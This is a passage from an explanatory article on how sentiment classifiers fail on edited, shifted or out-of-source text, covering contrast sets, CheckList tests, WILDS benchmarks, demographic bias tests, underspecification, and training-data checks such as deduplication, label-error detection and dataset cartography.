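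For a better test, the researchers applied the models trained on 3,400 reviews to text by other people, namely Amazon reviews from six product categories, tweets and Yelp reviews. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after training on only the original reviews, then after training on both the original and edited reviews. The table adds a fifth model, which uses word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained network older than BERT.

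| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell slightly in the other, the ELMo model on Amazon reviews. These gains are the best evidence in the paper that the models learned something about sentiment in general from the revisions. They don't prove that the models improved by dropping spurious cues, because words such as "great" and "amazing" are common in product reviews and tweets, and extra training on them would also help. Later researchers have disputed how reliably training on edited reviews helps.

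Naive Bayes was also an exception when the revisions were a small part of the training set. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 originals raised the SVM from 60.9% to 76.2% on revised reviews and BERT from 88.3% to 93.9%, with no loss on originals. Naive Bayes rose from 42.8% to 48.4%, still worse than guessing. This is probably because it sets its weights by counting words over the whole training set, where originals outnumber revisions by eleven to one. The other models adjust their weights to reduce their errors, so they respond more to the reviews they get wrong. With equal numbers of each version, naive Bayes reached 91.2%.

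### Edits by experts

If the crowd workers' style caused much of the drop, edits by other people might give a different result. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), by Matt Gardner and colleagues, describes such edits for ten datasets, including IMDb. A contrast set is a test example and slightly changed versions of it, most with a different correct answer. People who know the task write the changes without trying to fool a particular model.

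Three annotators edited the same 488 IMDb test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used, along with 100 of their validation reviews. They also had to keep each review factually consistent. The work took about 70 hours, or seven minutes a review, including checks. The researchers used the same BERT set-up and training data as the earlier study to compare the two groups of editors directly.

Some edits are very small. One reviewer, who had high hopes for a film despite a bad newspaper review, was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end". The annotator changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". The edited text still mentions the bad newspaper review, so a classifier has to separate the newspaper critic's opinion from the reviewer's. In another review, the annotator changed "It is really the weakest part" to "It is not the weakest part", which reverses the statement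 but keeps its most negative word.

Gardner and colleagues report that, across the ten datasets, models scored significantly lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. The drop therefore isn't specific to edits by one group of crowd workers. But edited reviews of any kind may be harder to read than ordinary ones, because a few new phrases have to outweigh text written to express the opposite view.

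Contrast sets also come with a stricter score called consistency, the share of sets in which a model labels every version correctly. The SVM of Kaushik and colleagues would score at most 51% on their pairs, even though it labelled 80% of the original reviews correctly.

### Edits that target one ability

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took a different approach. Their method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where programmers test one function of a program at a time. It has three types of test:

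- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple sentences with a known label. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many variants.
- **Invariance tests** change something that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name. The model fails if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.
- **Directional tests** add text with a known effect. After someone adds "You are lame" to a tweet, the score should not become more positive.

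Only the first type of test needs labelled sentences. The other two compare a model's predictions before and after an edit to the text, so testers can run them on unlabelled text.

The researchers tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold at the time, along with BERT and RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but has improved pretraining. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the film sentences in SST-2, where BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa scored 94.8%. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed. The invariance tests used tweets about airlines.

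| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated complaint: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words between negation and praise | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
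| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swap a word that carries no opinion for a similar one | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

The invariance tests give the clearest evidence that the classifiers rely on irrelevant text. Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet about airport staff doesn't change the opinion or introduce an editor's writing style. Yet Google's label changed in 15.1% of such cases. Adding a random user name to the end of a tweet changed Amazon's label in almost a quarter of cases.

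Another test used sentences such as "I am a black woman", which express no opinion. The commercial systems always labelled them neutral. The fine-tuned BERT always gave a negative label to sentences containing "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and a positive label to those containing "Asian" or "straight". BERT had learned only two labels, which made it hard to give a neutral answer, but that doesn't explain why its errors depended on the group.

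An ordinary test set can hide a classifier's weakness with negation. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain a negation, and BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of those correctly. Other words probably reveal the opinion in most of these sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote tests in which the label depended on the negation, and BERT failed most of the sentences in two of them. RoBERTa did much better, but still failed 30% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

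These percentages don't estimate how often the systems would err on real reviews. The researchers chose to present tests with high failure rates, and customers rarely write sentences like those that mention Tuesday between a negation and a compliment. The tests also used sentences about airlines, whereas BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on film reviews. Even so, these two models beat the commercial systems on almost every test that didn't require a neutral answer, although the companies advertised their services for social media.

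The team behind Microsoft's service also used the method in a session of about five hours. The team devised about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The team's existing checks already covered negation, but less thoroughly.

### Newer models

All of these results date from 2020 or earlier. No published study appears to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on the edited IMDb reviews. Such a test would need to account for the fact that a large language model may have trained on both versions of the reviews, which have been public since 2020.

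The closest evidence for prompted models comes from *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to make small changes to test texts, including negation, typos and changes of style, with about 100 examples of each. Annotators labelled the changed texts without seeing the original labels, which guards against edits that fail to have the intended effect. On sentiment, the large language models were more stable than fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and reasoning models such as GPT-5 seemed more stable still. Across all the tasks, fluent changes, especially negation, caused more trouble than typos.

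In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) used tests modelled on CheckList to evaluate GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on sentiment and question answering, and reported various language errors. Their sentiment data contained only 50 chat messages, so a single message can change a score by two percentage points.

Larger automated tests have a different weakness, which is that they report some failures where the model did nothing wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers about 550,000 comparisons on four tasks, including sentiment, and reports an average failure rate of 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that when researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. If that sample is typical, the true average failure rate is closer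 to 11%.

Negation still causes errors in models from 2026, at least outside sentiment analysis. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares models' answers to a prompt and to its negated version. When the prompt was negated, the models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed only 28.9% to 62.6% of their originally correct answers and repeated the rest.

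## How do review classifiers behave on text from other sources?

Tests on edited reviews measure how a classifier responds to changes a researcher chose. In ordinary use, the texts change because a company sells something new, different customers write reviews, or years pass. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts, but mainly to compare two training sets. Other researchers have measured the effects of a new product, reviewer or year separately. Accuracy often falls by only a few percentage points on average, but it varies widely between products and between reviewers.

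### Other products

The same words can express different opinions about different products. "It put me to sleep" is a complaint about a film but praise for a mattress. More often, a word that is useful for classifying reviews of one product is rare in reviews of another. A classifier trained on book reviews learns a weight for "well-written", which seldom helps with electronics reviews, but learns little about "reliable", which would help. All of these are genuine cues under the causal definition, so a classifier can do worse on a new type of product without having relied on anything spurious.

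The standard test of this problem comes from *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007). Its benchmark has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from each of four Amazon categories: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Researchers still use it, usually by training on three categories, testing on the fourth, and repeating until each has been the test category (*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, 2025).

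It is hard to know what to compare a classifier's accuracy on a new source with, because some sources are easier to classify than others. For *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, Koh and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. The model predicted the exact number of stars from one to five, so its scores are lower than those of a classifier with two labels. It got 75.4% right on new reviews from the four training categories. On unseen categories, its accuracy ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards. Gift card reviews must be easier to classify, since the model had never trained on them.

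Koh and colleagues separated the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the reviews by training other models on the target categories and testing them on the same reviews. A model trained on clothing reviews got 83.0% of them right, and the model trained on the four other categories got 75.2%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. A developer who compared the 75.2% on clothing with the 75.4% on the training categories would have concluded that accuracy barely fell.

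The loss was 2 points for pet supplies and smaller or absent for most other categories. But some of the comparison models were trained on far fewer reviews, which lowered their scores and may have hidden part of the loss.

Variety in the training data helped slightly. Koh and colleagues compared their model trained on four categories of reviews with one trained on the same number of book reviews. The four-category model scored 4.2 points higher on garden products and 3.3 points higher on toys, but no higher on the Kindle Store, where the products are mostly books.

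Prompted models have no training category in this sense, but the wording of a prompt can cause a similar failure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tested whether models associate a prompt's grammatical pattern with the subject area in which they usually meet it. In a test on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, that replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% in the usual subject area to 36% in another. Accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B, an open model, but by only 3 points for Llama-4-Maverick. The size of the drop depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini lost 56 points in the synonym test but only 6 in one of the tests that distorted the prompt's meaning or fluency more severely.

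### Other reviewers

Amazon-WILDS, another of the benchmarks by Koh and colleagues, reproduces the situation of a company that trains a classifier on its existing customers' reviews and then uses it on new customers. Its training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and its test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other people. The task is again to predict the exact number of stars. The researchers used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and calculated its accuracy for each reviewer.

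Accuracy averaged 71.9% but ranged from 12% to 100% across individual reviewers. For the lowest tenth, about 133 people, the model classified at most 53.8% of reviews correctly. Chance explains only part of this spread. If all reviewers were equally easy to classify and had 75 reviews each, the cutoff for the lowest tenth would be 65.4%.

Unfamiliarity with the reviewers explains little of the remaining gap. When Koh and colleagues tested the model on new reviews by people in the training set, its accuracy averaged 74.7% overall and was 57.3% for the worst-served tenth of reviewers. Accuracy was about 3 points lower for reviewers outside the training set, but the gap between the average reviewer and the worst-served tenth was 17 to 18 points whether or not the reviewers were in the training set.

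A classifier may do badly on some reviewers because their texts reveal little about their ratings, in which case no classifier could do well on them. Another possible reason is that reviewers use the scale differently. For example, two customers may both write "works fine", but one gives five stars to anything that arrives intact and the other saves them for the best purchase of the year. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested this second explanation by giving a model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, alongside the review to classify. Accuracy rose both on average and for the tenth of reviewers on whom the model did worst, so a person's writing evidently contains some information about how they award stars.

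Amazon-WILDS probably overstates how much a two-label classifier's accuracy would vary between reviewers, because it counts confusing four stars with five as an error. In a positive-or-negative task, both ratings are positive.

The result also varies between websites. In a similar test on Yelp reviews, Koh and colleagues found an average accuracy of 71.5%. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of reviewers was 56.0%, compared with the 60.1% that chance variation alone would give. Each reviewer had only 25 test reviews, so the gap between 56.0% and 60.1% is about one review per person.

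### Later years

Review classifiers seem to get only slightly worse with age, even though new products, slang and film titles appear every year. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It was never more than 1.1 points behind a model trained on reviews from the later period.

On Yelp, the largest gap between models trained on older and recent data was about 3 points, for reviews from 2018. Comparing one model's accuracy on old and new reviews would have missed this gap. The model trained on reviews up to 2013 labelled 71.4% of its training reviews correctly and 76.0% of later ones, because the later reviews were easier. A model trained on recent data did better still on those later reviews.

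LongEval, a 2023 competition, asked teams to build sentiment classifiers that would stay accurate over shorter and longer periods. *Keeping in Time* (Ninalga, 2023) describes the system that came second, with an overall score of 0.6923. The system puts the date in front of each text so that the model can take the period into account. Over the shorter period, its relative performance drop was 6.56%, the smallest in the competition. A drop of that size would take a classifier from a score of 0.70 to about 0.65.

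That figure is larger than the losses on Amazon and Yelp, but they aren't directly comparable. A relative drop compares a system's scores on texts from two periods, and the later texts may be harder. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two models on texts from the same period. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) also found that how well classifiers perform over time varies substantially between datasets, and recommends testing on several periods and datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a restaurant-review classifier and a tweet classifier will need retraining equally often.

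### People mentioned in the text

A text can also mention different people than the training data does. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote 8,640 short sentences to test the effect of names and gender words. They built the sentences from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and replaced [person] with phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son", or with first names common among African Americans or European Americans.

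Fifty teams in a 2018 competition on the emotions in tweets ran their systems on these sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose. They submitted 219 sets of predictions. Some rated how strongly a text expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness, and 36 rated how positive it was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of those 36 gave one group a higher average score, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

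| Comparison | First group higher | Second group higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male phrases and names | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| African American and European American names | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The differences were common but mostly small. Among submissions with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, although the gap for one pair of sentences reached 0.34. The gender comparison used 1,584 pairs of scores for each submission, enough for a small but consistent difference to be statistically significant. A shift of 0.03 would change a positive or negative label only if the score was close to the cutoff between them. It could still matter to a hotel that ranked its staff by the average sentiment of reviews that name them.

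The training tweets don't seem to be the main source of the racial difference. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a linear model that used only the words in those tweets. Its scores for the two groups of names differed very little, and its positivity scores were slightly higher for African American names, the opposite of most submissions. Many teams had added word lists or networks pretrained on other text, and these may have introduced the difference, though the researchers did not test this.

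Choosing the most accurate system would not have reliably avoided the problem. Most submissions without a significant difference did poorly on the ordinary test tweets. However, the best submissions on positivity tended to have smaller gaps between individual pairs than mid-ranked ones.

The gender gaps grew slightly in sentences with no emotion word, such as "I saw [person] in the market". Where the female version scored higher, the average gap in positivity across all 36 submissions was 0.025, compared with 0.020 for the full set of sentences. A weak cue has more influence when the model detects no stronger evidence, as with the name in "A tedious Spielberg film".

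### Texts without a clear opinion

Many of the texts a deployed classifier receives express no opinion, or more than one. A customer may ask whether a blender comes with a lid, or praise a hotel's location but criticise its beds. A classifier with two labels has to classify each of these texts as positive or negative, because its two probabilities always add up to 100%.

With the weights from the earlier example, "Spielberg was born in Cincinnati" gets a score of +0.8 and a 69% probability of being positive. A sentence that mentions him twice gets 83%.

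Developers can't reliably recognise such texts by probabilities near 50%, even with a simple linear model. Suppose a reviewer describes a film's strengths using twelve mildly positive words, each with a weight of +0.4, and its weaknesses using six negative words, each with a weight of −0.4. The score is 2.4, and the probability of a positive label is 92%. If the reviewer wrote twice as much in the same proportions, the opinion would be no clearer, but the score would rise to 4.8 and the probability to 99% because the model would add up more words.

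Training also pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. If a model labels a positive review correctly with a score of 2, its loss on that review is 0.127. Doubling every weight raises the score to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018. Mistakes on other reviews and the penalty on large weights limit this growth. Lukewarm reviews would limit it too, but collections such as IMDb leave them out. The probabilities may therefore be accurate for clearly favourable or unfavourable texts but unreliable for the rest.

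A classifier's estimate of the share of positive messages can be far off even when its test score is correct. For example, a company might receive 10,000 customer messages, of which 3,500 are praise, 3,500 are complaints and 3,000 are neutral questions. Its classifier labels 92% of the praise and 92% of the complaints correctly, but labels every question positive. The errors on praise and complaints cancel out, so it labels 6,500 messages positive. The company would conclude that 65% of its messages were favourable, when the true figure is 35%. Testing the classifier only on praise and complaints could not reveal this error.

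With a prompted model, a developer can add "neutral", "mixed" or "no opinion" to the list of labels. But testing whether the model uses those labels well requires texts that fit them.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

Even on texts with a clear opinion, a classifier's test score does not determine how it will behave on text from other sources. Suppose "masterpiece" and "8/10" always occur together in the training reviews. A linear model gives such a review the same score whether the two weights are +4 and 0, +2 and +2, or 0 and +4. All three versions therefore make identical predictions on a test set where the cues still occur together. On a website whose users don't type ratings, the last version adds nothing to a review's score for the word "masterpiece".

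D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The same data and training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples, and the developer cannot tell from the test score which of them they have.

In logistic regression, a penalty on the squares of the weights leads to the solution with weights of +2 and +2. A neural network such as BERT has many solutions of nearly equal quality. The one that training reaches depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training reviews. Two developers who use the same code and data but different seeds can therefore get classifiers that rely on different cues.

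The table shows an invented example with 5,000 test reviews. Both models are right about 4,600 of them, or 92%.

| Test reviews | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 complaints that name an admired director | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| 4,800 other reviews | 4,420 (92.1%) | 4,480 (93.3%) |
| All 5,000 | 4,600 (92%) | 4,600 (92%) |

Model B relies more on directors' names than Model A does, which makes it slightly more accurate on the larger group and much less accurate on the smaller one. If an admired director releases a bad film and half of the incoming reviews are complaints that name him, Model A scores 91% and Model B scores 77%, assuming accuracy within each group stays the same. The developer could have seen this difference beforehand only by measuring accuracy on the 200 complaints separately.

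Actual models don't always diverge this much. Koh and colleagues repeated their experiments at least three times on each dataset. Across eight datasets of images, molecules and code, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.0 points on familiar data and 2.6 on shifted data. On Amazon-WILDS it was 0.1 for average accuracy and 0.8 for the worst-served tenth, which is a much smaller group. Koh and colleagues suggest that their runs diverged less because the training data came from many sources and because they chose settings using data from sources outside the training set. A developer who trains and tunes on a single website has neither advantage.

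### Testing on a second corpus

The most direct check is to test the classifier on texts that other people collected from another source. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, Haroon (2026) recommends measuring accuracy on held-out texts from the training corpus, on a second corpus without further training, and on the held-out texts again with text length controlled.

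Length needs its own test because a classifier can use it to predict the label. In one of the news collections that Haroon used, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Reviews could have the same problem if unhappy customers write more. Haroon cut every article to 50 words, which weakens the cue but doesn't remove it, since many real articles were already shorter. A stricter test would compare positive and negative texts of similar length.

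Haroon also counts how often the model predicts each label. If half of the second corpus is positive and the model scores 50%, it may be guessing, or it may be labelling every text negative. If it labels every text negative, that suggests one property of the new texts, such as their length or style, is outweighing all the others in the model's predictions. Training on the second corpus and testing on the first can show whether the problem is specific to one of them.

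*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tests sentiment classifiers on text from a different source than their training data. The researchers train classifiers on SST-2 or a collection of tweets, freeze them, and apply them to 20,000 Amazon reviews, half of which are positive. They use the Amazon labels to balance the sample and score the predictions, but not to train the classifiers or choose their settings, so the reviews remain a test on unseen data.

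With a sample of 20,000 reviews, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about 0.4 points. That margin accounts only for which reviews were drawn from the Amazon collection, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifiers would do on hotel reviews. SST-2's labels come from readers and Amazon's from star ratings, so some apparent errors will be cases where a reader would disagree with the stars.

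A company that knows where it will use a classifier can reduce this uncertainty by labelling a random sample of the texts it expects to receive, including neutral ones. With 400 texts and an accuracy of about 85%, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. That is too wide to detect the slow decline on Amazon reviews, but narrow enough to distinguish Model A from Model B after the bad film.

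## What can inspecting the training data reveal?

Testing on a second source requires a trained classifier and newly labelled texts. A developer can look for misleading cues earlier, in the training reviews, by reading some of them, removing duplicates, ranking words by their association with the label, searching for wrong labels and recording how a model learns each review. These checks only identify possible misleading cues, because a word that predicts the label in the data may have no effect on the classifier. A further test on the model is needed to determine whether it does.

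### Reading reviews

Only reading the reviews can reveal a cue that nobody thought to count. Someone who reads a hundred reviews will notice leftover web-page code, reviews in another language, or a line such as "Recommended" that the website added. They will also notice typed ratings, which word counts can garble. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, ignores one-character words when counting, so "8/10" and "3/10" both become "10".

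A random sample of reviews can easily miss a rare cue. In the earlier example, 250 of 50,000 reviews mention Spielberg. A random sample of 200 contains one such review on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, if a cue is absent from n random reviews, one can be about 95% confident that it occurs in less than 3/n of the collection, or 1.5% for a sample of 200.

A developer who already suspects a cue can read a slice, a group of reviews that share some property. Useful slices include the shortest and longest reviews, those from a single product or year, and those that contain a digit. Reading both favourable and unfavourable reviews that mention "horror" may help explain why the word predicts the label. For instance, most of the complaints may come from a few people who dislike the genre. But judging the strength of an association by eye is unreliable. If 12 of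 the 20 "horror" reviews someone reads are negative, that is only weak evidence of an association, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time.

It also helps to hide the labels, guess each one from the text and then compare the guesses with the labels. Otherwise, a reader who knows that a review is negative will tend to find a complaint in it.

### Removing duplicates

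If one copy of a review lands in the training set and another in the test set, a model can classify the test copy correctly from memory. The effect on the score is usually small. Suppose 4% of a collection consists of reviews that occur exactly twice. Randomly splitting the collection into equal training and test sets separates about half of these pairs, so about 2% of the test reviews have a copy in the training set, and a score of 90% rises to 90.2% at most.

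Copies can distort word counts much more. Suppose a word occurs in 40 reviews, half of them positive, and a seller posts one of the positive reviews another 60 times. The word now occurs in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive, which gives a z-statistic of 6. That exceeds the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used, although the copies add no independent evidence about the word. Every other word in the review also gains 60 positive occurrences.

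Developers can easily find exact copies by converting every review to lower case, removing spacing and punctuation, and comparing the results. For near copies, they often use Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words or short phrases that two reviews share divided by the number that occur in either. If two reviews share 60 phrases and each has 20 others, their similarity is 60/100, or 0.6. Developers have to choose the minimum score that counts as a copy, and if they set it too low, they will merge reviews by different people.

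Hundreds of customers may independently write "Great product", so identical reviews aren't always duplicates. Deleting all but one would make the training set less like the text the classifier will receive. Identical texts with different labels are worth checking before anyone deletes them. If one customer writes "It does the job" and gives four stars, and another writes the same and gives two, no classifier can predict both ratings correctly from the text.

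Removing duplicates does not address related reviews that are worded differently, such as reviews of the same film, which Maas and colleagues kept in the same half of their data.

### Ranking words by association with the label

A program that counts how often each word occurs with each label can find weaker patterns than a reader can. The odds ratio is a common way to express the result. If a word occurs in 300 of 2,500 positive reviews and 100 of 2,500 negative ones, its odds are 300 to 2,200 in positive reviews and 100 to 2,400 in negative ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.3.

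| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 300 | 2,200 |
| Negative reviews | 100 | 2,400 |

Among reviews with the cue, the odds of a positive label are 300 to 100, or 3. Among the rest they are 2,200 to 2,400, or 0.92. The odds ratio is 3/0.92, or about 3.3. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Of the reviews with the cue, 75% are positive, compared with 48% of the others, so they are about 1.6 times as likely to be positive, not 3.3 times.

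The cue's precision and coverage are useful alongside the odds ratio. Precision is the share of reviews containing the cue that have the associated label, here 75%. Coverage is the share of reviews with that label that contain the cue, here 300 of 2,500, or 12%.

The odds ratio does not show how much data it is based on. A word that occurs in three positive reviews and one negative review also has a ratio of about 3, but if the word had nothing to do with the label, at least three of its four reviews would still be positive 31% of the time. For the cue that occurs in 400 reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 4.1. Ranking by odds ratio therefore fills the top of the list with rare words, while ranking by the z-statistic favours common ones. Setting a minimum count and testing each ratio for significance screens out the least reliable ratios.

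Either ranking covers only the features that the program counts. A count of single words won't show a difference in length between positive and negative reviews, and it can miss "not" when the word is equally common with both labels. The list also mixes genuine and spurious cues. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "awful" usually rank highest, so a developer looking for directors' names has to read further down.

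### Why thousands of tests need a correction

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the cue and the label were unrelated. A cutoff of 0.05 is reasonable for a single cue, but a developer who tests 10,000 cues unrelated to the label at that cutoff will get about 500 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction, which Gardner and colleagues used, would lower the cutoff to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. That makes even one false alarm unlikely, at the cost of missing many real associations. Since the developer is going to examine the candidates anyway, a few false ones do little harm, and it makes more sense to limit their share. This share is the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control it:

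1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 0.05, where m is the number of tests.
3. Keep the k cues up to that rank.

Suppose the 800th smallest of 10,000 p-values is 0.004, which equals (800/10,000) × 0.05, and no larger one meets the condition. The developer then keeps 800 cues. Even if none of the 10,000 had a real association, only about 40 would have p-values of 0.004 or lower by chance, so at most about 5% of the 800 should be false.

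The selected cues' odds ratios will still be too high on average, because some cues rank near the top partly by chance and the procedure doesn't correct for that. Retesting the cues on reviews that weren't used to select them gives fairer estimates and removes most of the remaining false alarms. Of 40 selected cues that are unrelated to the label, only about one would again be significant at 0.05 and point in the same direction.

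This replication works only if the developer removes duplicates before dividing the data. Otherwise, the seller's 61 copies appear in both parts and produce the same pattern in each. Replication also doesn't identify spurious cues such as "Spielberg", which a random test split misses too.

### Finding wrong labels

Word rankings take the labels as given, but some reviews have the wrong one. A customer may mistake one star for the best score, for example. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that uses a classifier's own predictions to find such reviews. For two labels, it works as follows:

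1. Divide the reviews into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and record the probabilities it gives to the reviews it hasn't seen.
2. Average the predicted probability of "positive" over all reviews labelled positive. This is the threshold for the positive label. Calculate the negative threshold in the same way.
3. Count a review as probably mislabelled if its probability for the other label reaches that label's threshold. If both probabilities reach their thresholds, the higher one decides.
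4. Use these counts to estimate what share of each label is wrong, and so how many errors the dataset contains.

If the thresholds are 0.90 for positive and 0.80 for negative, a review labelled negative counts as a probable error when its probability of being positive is 0.93, but not when it is 0.85. A cutoff of 0.50 would treat both as errors. The higher threshold for positive allows for a classifier that is generally more confident about positive reviews.

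The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not on the text. That is doubtful for reviews, because readers are probably more likely to dispute the label of a sarcastic or mixed review than that of a plain one.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets, including the IMDb test set. They used fastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors, and ranked reviews by the gap between its probabilities for the given label and the other label. The method flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 reviews. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each flagged review and chose the given label, the other label, both or neither. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

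| Workers' verdict on the flagged IMDb reviews | Reviews | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the given label | 585 | 2.3% |
| Majority for the other label | 173 | 0.7% |
| No majority | 552 | 2.2% |

The published error rate of 2.90% combines the last two rows. Only 173 reviews, about 0.7% of the test set, had a clear majority for the opposite label, which is evidence that the original label was plainly wrong. The other 552 are better described as disputed. Many may have text that is more mixed than their star ratings suggest, even though the collection excludes reviews with middling scores.

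Disputed labels matter more as classifiers improve. A model with 93% accuracy makes 1,750 errors on the IMDb test set, and the 725 wrong or disputed labels could account for up to 41% of them. A half-point difference in accuracy between two such models may therefore reflect how well each predicts questionable labels.

The search also misses errors. Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to examine unflagged images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but did not check the unflagged IMDb reviews. The experts rejected the given label for 16% of these images, which implies an error rate near 20% for the whole set, not the 6% originally estimated. In most of these cases, they judged that both candidate labels applied or neither did. They found a clear alternative for only 3.2%. Film reviews have two possible labels, so the ImageNet rate is a poor guide to how many errors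 the IMDb search missed.

The main danger for a developer concerned about spurious cues is acting on the flags automatically. If a complaint mentions Spielberg three times and contains no other word the model has learned, the linear model with a weight of +0.8 for "Spielberg" gives it a 92% probability of being positive. This is above the example's threshold of 0.90, so confident learning flags the complaint as mislabelled. A developer who then deletes it or changes its label removes one of the few reviews that could have reduced the model's reliance on the name. The IMDb workers upheld the original label for 45% of the flagged reviews, so someone should read flagged reviews before deleting or relabelling them.

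Some label errors follow a pattern that a classifier can learn. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures whose labels workers had corrected. The classifier that matched the original, wrong labels most often ranked 29th on the corrected labels, and the one that matched the wrong labels least often ranked first. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test set, because these pictures are a small part of it. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on reviews.

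### How a model learns each review

Confident learning uses one prediction per review. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead follow each training example while a model learns. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, they record the probability p that the model gives to the example's label. Over E epochs, they calculate:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

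variability = √( [(p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E )

Confidence is the mean of the recorded probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. Plotting one against the other produces a map of the dataset with three regions. The table gives invented probabilities for a typical review in each region.

| Region | Probability of the given label after each of five epochs | Confidence | Variability |
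|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many hard examples had wrong labels. To check, they reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a gap to fill, choosing only examples that had been easy. When they retrained the model, its confidence in the labels of these examples fell sharply. They then used low confidence to flag probable errors in the original labels, and annotated a sample again without seeing those labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. The figures for SNLI were 76% and 4%.

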